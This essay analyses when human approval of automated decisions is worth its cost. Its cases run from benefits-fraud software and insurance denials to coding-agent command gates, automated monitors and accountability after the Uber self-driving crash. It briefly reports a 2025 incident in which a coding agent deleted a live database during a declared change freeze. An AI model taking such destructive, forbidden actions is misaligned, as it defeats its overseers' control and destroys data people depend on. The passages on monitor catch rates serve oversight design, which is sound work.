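Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by comparing claimants' records with those of their employers. It accused tens of thousands of people, who faced penalties of up to four times the money they had supposedly taken. The agency later reviewed the accusations and found that 85% of the about 40,000 made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had some involvement.

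The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but the cases were not assigned at random, so staff may have handled ones where the evidence was clearer. About 9,900 people were still falsely accused of fraud after staff had been involved in their cases. The capability argument favours the staff over the software here, but an agency that is wrong 44% of the time should not be accusing anyone. Green advises improving software this poor or no longer using it, because adding a reviewer can make a bad system look safe.

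ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that condition. When they did not match, a doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each request.

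Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive treatments that patients had already received. ProPublica's figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. The software may have been fairly accurate, but a doctor could not have improved its decisions in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature was no evidence that the denial was medically sound.

### When officials overrule the software

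A reviewer who pays attention and often disagrees with the software can still make the results worse. For yes-or-no decisions, overruling the software reduces errors only if it was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases.

This standard is hard to meet when the software is accurate. The benefits agency's software gets 3% of large recoveries wrong, so a caseworker who blocked recoveries at random would be right 3% of the time. In the earlier example, the caseworkers were right in 10 of the 50 recoveries they blocked. That is 20% of the time, nearly seven times better than chance, but they still raised the number of errors from 30 to 60. The agency accepted this because a wrongful block does it so little harm. If the software's error rate fell to 1%, caseworkers would have to be more than 50 times better than chance to reduce the number of errors.

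American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial often receive a score that predicts the risk of releasing them, and they are free to ignore it. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often overrule recommendations to release people, which increases the number in jail, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

In a 2023 study of bail hearings, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well judges decided when they overruled an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They made more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

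This suggests that a court should track the results of each judge's overrides. If every judge can overrule the algorithm, the overrides will mostly add errors, but banning them would lose the contribution of the best judges. A court cannot see what a detained defendant would have done if released, however, so it needs statistical methods like those in the study to compare judges fairly.

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff also had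 the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when the score did not match that information.

Some users of AI agents also seem to supervise more actively as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users more often let it act without approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which they can do better than the agent because they know things about the project that it does not. The figures do not show how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped, so they cannot offset the finding that Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

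### What improves a review

Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer has some of the best support among the measures that might help. Green cites two experiments in which this kind of design improved the decisions people made with software. In one, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chooses its tools by staff preference may well reject the most effective ones.

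The analysts trial suggests that the benefit has limits. The analysts went against the agent in 14% of all the analytical decisions, but in 40% of those where they had already taken the opposite side. The difference is encouraging, although people who take a side early may simply hold stronger views, and in most of those decisions they still gave in. The benefits agency could therefore have caseworkers record their own figure for the debt before seeing the software's, and send the case to a second caseworker if the two figures differ, so that the first cannot switch to the software's figure unnoticed. This would take longer, since every case would need a full assessment, and it would not suit a coding agent that proposes hundreds of commands a day.

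Independent information probably matters more than any change to the screen. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that whether a person and a model do better together depends on both their accuracy and whether they make the same mistakes. In tests on real forecasting questions, current models did not meet the conditions for a joint gain, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

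If prompting the model does not make the errors differ, the organisation can try giving the reviewer different evidence. The warehouse worker's payslips would show that her wages covered three months, while a reviewer who only reread the employer's report would repeat the mistake. The bail study and the Allegheny case support this, because the people who corrected the software well had information it lacked. This support is good but indirect, since neither was an experiment that gave extra information to only some reviewers.

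Reviewers also need time, although more time does not guarantee a better review. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. With 20 people, this is only suggestive, but it shows why a daily case target can undo a rule that allows five minutes per case, since the reviewers who check most carefully will look the least productive.

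Reviewers need the authority to reject a decision in order to correct it, but there is little sign that this authority improves decisions by itself. Nearly all the judges in the bail study had it and used it badly. How an organisation grants the authority may also matter. Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for every override, which could deter careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree with the software than to override it. Green lists such requirements among the measures that still need testing. Requiring a sentence of explanation for approvals as well could remove the imbalance, though the analysts trial suggests that many of those sentences would come from the software.

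Planted errors might keep reviewers alert as well as measure their catch rate. People who search for rare things tend to miss them. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in images made to resemble luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports already insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that their screeners see. The recruiters' better results with a deliberately imperfect AI also hint that occasional mistakes keep people reading. But nobody had planted errors among the recruiters' cases and counted how many real errors they caught, which is what an agency would need to know.

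A more thorough change is to give the person and the machine different parts of the task instead of having both make the same decision. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs that divided the work this way did better. That result is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways, and the earlier review had found only three such experiments, too few to support a conclusion. At the benefits agency, the software could collect the records and do the arithmetic, which it does faster and more reliably than a caseworker. The caseworker would then use the payslips to decide only whether an unusual payment was a lump sum, and would not be asked to approve a debt the software had already calculated.

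## When risk justifies requiring a person

A reviewer who misses most of the software's mistakes can still be worth having if the few they catch would have cost enough. This was true of the benefits agency's caseworkers. To apply the risk argument elsewhere, an organisation has to compare the losses a gate prevents with the costs it adds, using six numbers, most of which it will have to estimate.

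### Weighing an approval gate

Suppose a company's coding agent proposes commands and a developer approves or refuses each one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a command is harmful | 0.001 |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful command runs | $100,000 |
| *d* | Catch rate | 13.6% |
| *f* | False block rate | 3% |
| *B* | Value of a harmless command | $20 |
| *c* | Cost of each review, including the delay | $5 |

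On average, the gate prevents losses of *p* × *d* × *L* per command. It costs *c* for the review, plus the value of the harmless commands that the developer refuses. The gate therefore pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *c*

The catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers. The false block rate is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject, since nearly all prompts are probably for harmless commands. The other values are only illustrative. With these numbers, the gate prevents $13.60 of losses per command and costs $5.60, so the company should keep it. At a catch rate of 5%, it would prevent only $5.00 of losses, less than it costs. The testers' catch rate fell to about that level late in a session, so a gate that saves money at the start of a session could lose money by the end.

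Most of the $5.60 is the developer's time. If a quick click costs 50 cents, including the interruption, the gate costs $1.10 and is worth having even at a 5% catch rate. However, a company cannot choose the cost and the catch rate separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A prompt that makes a command's effects easy to see could therefore make reviews cheaper and better. Hurrying the developer would also reduce the cost, but it would make the reviews worse.

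A human review is not justified if it costs more than the error it might correct, however doubtful the machine's answer is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows this for software that reads figures from financial documents.

The loss *L* should include any later mistakes that the first one causes, as when the benefits agency's software read back a false debt it had created and treated it as real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes make later ones more harmful. If a review costs $5, an unreviewed action does $1.50 of harm on average, and leaving every action unreviewed multiplies that harm by 2.5, the cheapest policy is to review about 22% of actions. This costs $3.64 per action, compared with $3.75 for reviewing none and $5 for reviewing all. The gain over no review is small,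 even though the model assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

### Putting the person behind an automated check

The company can also have a second model check the commands. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, it would prevent $89 of the company's losses per command. It would cost about 18 cents per command, given a running cost of 10 cents and the 0.4% false block rate that Anthropic measured earlier, so the risk clearly justifies it.

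A developer who reviews only the commands that pass the check can prevent much less harm. The check misses 11% of harmful commands, which leaves an expected loss of about $11 per command. If the developer caught 13.6% of those harmful commands, the gate would prevent $1.50 of loss but cost $5.60. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. At that rate, the gate prevents 57 cents of loss.

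A gate behind the check therefore saves money only if a harmful command costs nearly $1 million or more. Because this estimate rests on only six catches, the break-even loss could plausibly be from about $500,000 to over $2.5 million. If each review costs 50 cents, the central estimate falls to about $190,000.

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall as large as the actual one would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes such overlaps with a formula from research on software reliability:

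chance that both miss = (chance that one misses × chance that the other misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. The check missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, 9.5% would have got past both. The actual figure was 10.4%, so the covariance was 0.9 percentage points.

Ghanem, who is mainly concerned with one AI model checking code another has written, also proposes dividing the actual rate by the rate that independence predicts. For the testers and the check, the result is about 1.1. Its closeness to 1 is little reassurance, because the testers missed so much that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16 even if they had caught none of the 116. A company deciding whether to add a person should instead look at the person's catch rate on the cases its existing check misses.

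### What a person has to add

With losses of $100,000, a developer who reviews commands after the check would have to catch 51% of the harmful ones it missed to cover the $5.60. A developer who reads the same text and looks for the same signs of danger as the check is unlikely to catch that many.

People might catch what the check misses if they have information it lacks. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined depended on what the user had agreed to, and a developer who wrote "clean up the PR" knows what they meant. The paid testers were working on someone else's code and had no such knowledge, so the 5% figure may understate what a project's owner would catch. By the same reasoning, a company gains little by paying an outside contractor to approve its agent's commands.

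A reviewer can also seek information beyond what the request contains. Suppose a bank's software receives a convincing request to send a customer's savings to a new account. An employee can phone the customer on the number the bank already holds and ask whether they made the request, which rereading it could not reveal. This only works if the employee has time to make the call and authority to hold the payment until the customer answers.

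Even with the same information, a person may make different mistakes than a model. Ghanem expects people to share fewer mistakes with a model than another model would, because people learn differently and from different material. The evidence is indirect because it comes from inputs designed to fool software that classifies images or detects malware. The tester results suggest that many mistakes can still overlap.

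Automated checks can have each of these advantages too. As Ghanem acknowledges, a high risk shows that an independent check is needed, but the check does not have to be human. A bank's software could message the customer and hold the payment until they confirm it. A fixed rule that blocks uploads to any server outside an approved list does not share a language model's blind spots, although it does not prevent deletions.

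Using several different models also helps, but less than one might hope. Ghanem cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote many versions of the same program. Letting three versions vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining five models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their mistakes had been unrelated.

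Ghanem would still have people decide what the software is supposed to do, answer for the results, and stop it if an attacker has compromised its checks. None of these jobs requires a person to approve every action. Individual approval makes the most sense for the few actions where a mistake could be very costly, such as the changes to live systems that Anthropic advises people to review personally. A bad change may cost well over $1 million, and the engineer who runs the system probably knows things about it that aren't built into the check.

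### Actions that nobody can undo

The test compares running an action now with blocking it, but often a third choice is to wait and learn more. Waiting can be very valuable when nobody can undo the action. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for the development of natural land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but an owner who develops it now cannot get it back after discovering that it was worth more as it was. Economists call the expected gain from waiting for such information quasi-option value.

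The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to delete an old customer database. Deletion would save $10,000 in storage, but there is a 5% chance that somebody still needs the data, and losing it would then cost $150,000. The expected loss is therefore $7,500. Deleting the database now is worth $2,500 on average, so a simple comparison favours deletion.

But suppose an employee could spend a week asking every department, at a cost of $200, and find out for certain whether anyone needs the database. The company would then delete it only if nobody did, which is worth $9,300 on average. Waiting is worth $6,800 more than deleting the data immediately.

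This gain disappears if the company learns nothing during the week, because it then faces the same choice with $200 less. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns while waiting. A gate that holds the deletion for a week therefore only adds delay if the person who then decides has made no enquiries.

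The gain also disappears if the company can easily restore the data. Suppose restoring it from a backup costs $500 and also means losing the $10,000 saving. Deleting now is then worth $9,475, slightly more than waiting. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important consideration in deciding how much to automate, because it "converts an error into a cost". Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, and the data survived only because there was a snapshot. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving its rollback tools and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A backup reduces the loss from every bad deletion, including those a reviewer would have approved.

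*Metis AI* (2026) argues that most AI systems undervalue the chance to wait because they maximise expected value as if each decision were a single calculation. The problem lies in the options they compare. Maximising expected value can account for the benefit of waiting if waiting is one of those options, as it is in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis. Fisher likewise notes that waiting can be valuable even without a dislike of risk. The size of the benefit varies, and the OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

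Irreversibility therefore justifies a pause, but it does not always justify requiring a person. Software could e-mail the departments itself and keep the data for 30 days while they reply. If the replies require judgement, the company needs a person to decide, for instance if the legal department says it might need the records for a case that has not started yet.

### Rare disasters and unfamiliar work

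A one in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a gate would prevent $13.60 of expected loss per action in either case. But if the chance of the billion-dollar loss were one in 100 million, the gate would prevent only $1.36 and would not cover its cost. No company has enough experience to tell a one in 10 million chance from a one in 100 million chance. The catch rate is also a guess, because reviewers get little practice at spotting something that almost never happens.

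A company may also have too little reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for. A company worth $50 million can lose no more than that, so the gate saves it an expected 68 cents per action. Other people would bear the remaining $950 million of the loss. A regulator could therefore be right to require a gate that the company would rationally refuse to install. A hard limit on what the software can do, such as a maximum payment, may be better still, because it reduces the possible loss without anyone having to estimate the chance of a disaster or notice the danger in time.

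Unfamiliar work makes ordinary risks hard to estimate too. Suppose the company moves its agent to a new kind of project and thinks the rate of harmful commands is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The average of the two rates is about one in 200, because the higher rate accounts for almost all of it. Planning for a middle figure such as one in 1,000 would understate the risk. At one in 200, and without an automated check, the gate in the first example would prevent about $69 in losses per command.

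*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much time a worker loses by misjudging an AI's reliability. In the model, the worker takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix. If more than 8.5% of drafts contain errors, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time spent fixing missed errors. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is usually better to check too much than too little.

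Lijo also tested this with AI reviewers checking figures in company briefs. When the instructions made the drafting model seem ten times more accurate than it was, the reviewers checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they knew the true error rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but the same mistake is easy to make with software that has done well at other work.

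A gate on new work can also help a company learn how risky that work is. If one command in 100 were harmful, there would be only a 5% chance that the first 300 contained none, so checking them carefully would nearly settle which rate was right. The company may then be able to remove the gate. But it should not assume that its reviewers already know the dangers. On Air France 447, the autopilot was not programmed to handle the situation, and the pilots who took over had not been trained for it either.

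### When stopping does the harm

The case against requiring human approval is strongest when refusing or delaying an action would hurt someone. The benefits agency could safely hold deductions in a queue, but holding new claims would leave people without money while they waited.

Suppose 1% of new claims are fraudulent and each would cost the agency £1,500. Caseworkers catch half of them but wrongly block 5% of honest claims, and reviewing each claim costs £5. The gate prevents £7.50 of fraud per claim, so it is worthwhile if the agency counts only its own money. But if each honest claimant it blocks suffers £300 of harm from unpaid rent and expensive loans, the wrongful blocks add nearly £15 per claim, bringing the gate's total cost to almost £20 per claim.

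In an emergency, even a correct approval can come too late. An implanted defibrillator automatically shocks a dangerously fast heart. It sometimes delivers a shock by mistake, but a patient who needs one could die before a doctor responded.

Computer security has a similar problem. Suppose an alarm indicates that a computer is sending customer records to a thief, and such alarms are right 30% of the time. A real theft costs $10,000 a minute, and it takes ten minutes to find someone who can approve disconnecting the computer, so waiting for approval costs $30,000 on average. If disconnecting a computer by mistake costs $500 in lost work, disconnecting immediately costs $350 on average. The software should therefore disconnect the computer at once, and a person should decide when to reconnect it.

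For actions this urgent, Ghanem recommends that a person decide in advance what the software may do alone and within what limits, which keeps a human decision but lets the person make it calmly. The actions should be easy to reverse, such as a block on an internet address that expires by itself. People review a sample of the actions afterwards.

Requiring human confirmation can also become dangerous as a service grows, even if it was safe at first. According to Waymo, its taxis' requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights worked during smaller power cuts. A later, larger power cut in San Francisco left cars blocking junctions.

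Waiting for better information can also do lasting damage. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, delay avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows further irreversible warming. An organisation that treats "stop and ask" as automatically safe overlooks the harm that delay can cause.

### When to relax a gate

If only one command in 10,000 were harmful, the gate in the first example would prevent $1.36 in expected losses per command and still cost $5.60. The company could remove the gate, but it would first need good evidence that the rate was that low.

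Suppose the company checks *n* commands and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is *p* and the commands are independent, the chance of finding no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of one in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 commands, so that many harmless commands would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of harmless commands gives the approximate upper limit on the harm rate at the same confidence level.

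| Harm rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | A day and a half |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 300 days |

People often ask for far less evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a product that lets an agent take some kinds of action alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, and the paper concludes that its own product should require 3 to 15 times as many. A test of 30,000 cases is much stricter, but even a good agent could fail it. An agent that caused harm once in 100,000 actions, a tenth of the target rate of one in 10,000, would have about a one in four chance of failing.

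A clean record also depends on how well people were checking. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of harmful actions, and the rest never come to light, 30,000 apparently clean cases rule out only a harmful-action rate above about one in 1,360. Good reviewers can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that actions approved by a person are partly evidence about the person, who may have stopped the bad ones. The company needs to know how the agent behaves without a reviewer, so it should count harmful proposals as well as harmful results, and have somebody carefully audit a random sample.

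The past cases must also resemble the future ones. A test of 30,000 commands from a handful of similar projects provides much less information than 30,000 independent cases would. The test takes 300 days, and in that time the company may well replace the model and have to collect much of the evidence again. An attacker can also create the situations that the test left out.

Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. In November 2026, California nevertheless ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Millions of miles on other roads are little evidence of how a car handles roadworks on a freeway. The order also shows why a regulator should keep the power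 to restore a restriction after relaxing it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also supports relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Its companion report on AI agents says that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". It advises developers to grant autonomy based on an agent's actual performance, and it advises companies that use agents to match human review to the risk and reversibility of each action. It also recommends independent monitoring after approval, because an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates memories and encounters new conditions.

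This agrees with the statistics, although the guidance doesn't specify how many clean cases are enough. That number has to depend on the possible loss. If a harmful command could cost $10 million instead of $100,000, the gate in the first example would remain worthwhile until the harm rate fell below about one in 240,000, and proving that would take over 700,000 clean cases. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* therefore keeps the gate for actions such as deleting a code repository or changing who has access to a system, however clean the record.

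A permanent gate still has to do enough good to justify keeping it. Earned autonomy assumes that people provide real protection until the agent has proved itself. If they catch only 5% of the harmful commands that get past an automated check, the agent's lack of a track record is not a good reason to keep asking them. The company should improve the check, give the reviewers better information or limit what the agent can reach. If none of these reduces the risk enough, the company should not let the agent do that work, even with human approval.

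## When accountability justifies requiring a person

Even a reviewer who catches too few errors to justify the cost may seem necessary, because somebody has to answer for the decision. An approval gate puts an official's name on the decision, but that official may be unable to answer for it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that publishes its software's error rates is transparent, but it is accountable in this sense only if a particular body can question it about them. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but often get people compensated.

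### The responsibility gap

Holding someone responsible for an action is fair only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies this principle to machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

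A machine that learns while in use can fall outside both cases. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the firm a lot of money. The building's staff did not set the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings. If nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, there is a responsibility gap.

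An apparent remedy is to have an expert verify each of the machine's decisions and accept responsibility for them. Matthias considers this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer and dismisses it in a footnote as "the trivial solution". The system was meant for places without a pathologist, and nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available to check it. That objection is weaker today, since checking finished work can take much less time than doing it.

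Matthias makes a better objection, that nobody can supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too fast for them. A person who signs off on such a machine's decisions has no more control than the staff of the office tower. Blaming that person would close the responsibility gap, but by committing the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid.

Many failures of automated systems involve no gap of this kind. The benefits agency's software does not learn. It charges the warehouse worker because somebody decided that it should check only for overpayments, and it is hard to find out who. An official may have written the specification, a contractor may have written the code, and a committee may have approved it, and some of these people will have left. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Requiring a caseworker's signature adds another person, who is the easiest to identify and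 may have had the least to do with the mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

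Elish's other main example is Air France 447. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

The person nearest a failure does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that by the time the accidents became public, the manufacturer had already been blamed after months of inquiries.

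Elish also discusses a crash that was still under investigation at the time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by federal safety investigators at the NTSB, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

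| Time before impact | The software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Is driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as a bicycle or an unknown object | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back emergency braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
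| 0.02 seconds | Has not braked hard, because a crash is now unavoidable | Starts to steer away |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms and to give the driver time to act. It had set the car to brake hard only if that would prevent a crash, not to reduce the force of an unavoidable one. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her previous movements, and it could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally seen people do that. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off to avoid radar interference.

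About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Earlier in the same trip, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the collision was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and by failing to guard against their complacency. It also named Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's lax oversight as contributing causes. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

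The criminal law held only the last person in the chain responsible, the backup driver, Vasquez. In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Polk (2019), announced in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without explaining why. Polk had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and then sent it back to that office to consider other charges. According to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor's statement that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

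Vasquez had more control than the people in Elish's other examples. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program, but the NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Holding her accountable for that is reasonable. But people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed most of the other safeguards against inattention.

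Uber did face consequences. Fortune (2019) reported that it settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. When it resumed testing elsewhere in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, and installed a camera system that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. All of this happened nearly two years before Vasquez was charged, so her prosecution cannot have prompted it. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, neither case led to a trial where Uber's decision-makers would have had to explain their decisions.

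The driver's presence therefore gave prosecutors somebody to charge but did little to make anyone explain the delayed braking or the unwatched cameras. Green describes a similar outcome in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

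### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for human control that would make someone morally responsible for the outcome. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

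The benefits agency's software fails the tracking condition in the warehouse worker's case. The agency's reason for recovering money is that a claimant received more than she was due. The two months without wages show that the worker did not, but they make no difference to what the software does. They still make no difference if a caseworker approves the debt without seeing them.

A caseworker who sees only the final figure cannot satisfy the tracing condition either, because they cannot understand how the software reached it. The agency might still satisfy the condition through somebody else, such as a head of claims who knew that the software ignored months without wages and decided to use it anyway. That official would be the right person for the warehouse worker to hold accountable.

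Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. Suppose the agency fixed the software to account for the empty months, and the head of claims understood its remaining weaknesses and accepted responsibility for them. The software could then issue debts by itself and still be under meaningful human control. The account is more demanding than a rule that requires a signature, because control depends on what the signature can change, but it gives less support for requiring a person to approve every case.

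### Being heard, and being judged by an equal

Some arguments for a human decision would hold even if the software never made a mistake. A claimant may want to tell her side to somebody who can understand it and change the result. Green cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Those feelings may fade as people get used to software, but a claimant with no chance to put her case has lost something even if she doesn't mind.

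This argument supports a hearing more than it supports an approval gate, because a caseworker can approve a debt without speaking to the claimant. Taking her call a week later counts as a hearing, provided the caseworker can cancel the debt.

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) defends human judgment on the ground that, in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant. This gives the juror a reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and it means that citizens are governing themselves when they judge each other. A machine cannot go to prison, so it cannot switch roles with a defendant, and the paper concludes that courts will not be ready for robot jurors until they have robot defendants.

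In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this relationship makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that being able to swap places matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the purpose of being able to swap places is to restrain cruelty, a legal limit on sentences could partly serve that purpose.

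The argument from role reversal is most convincing for juries, whose members come from the general public and must hear the whole case. It is weaker for officials. A caseworker could lose their job and need benefits, but this will not make them merciful if they spend 72 seconds on each file. People with discretion can also show mercy unequally, as when some judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

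Another argument rests on democratic authority. Taking money from a citizen is an exercise of public power. Bovens describes how voters pass that power to their representatives, and how it then passes to ministers and civil servants. In turn, civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and representatives to voters. Software has no place in this chain, but accountability can be preserved if a minister answers for the rules the software applies.

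The chain of democratic authority is more likely to break when the law leaves part of the decision open. Whether wages cover one month or three is a question of fact, but whether repaying a debt would cause a family "undue hardship" requires somebody to decide what a family should have to endure. If software settles that question case by case, nobody in the chain has decided it. Green would therefore let software handle decisions that follow fixed rules, if tests show it can be trusted, and keep people in charge of those that need discretion. Democratic authority is a much stronger reason to require a human decision about hardship than about how many months the wages cover.

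### A right to a good machine instead

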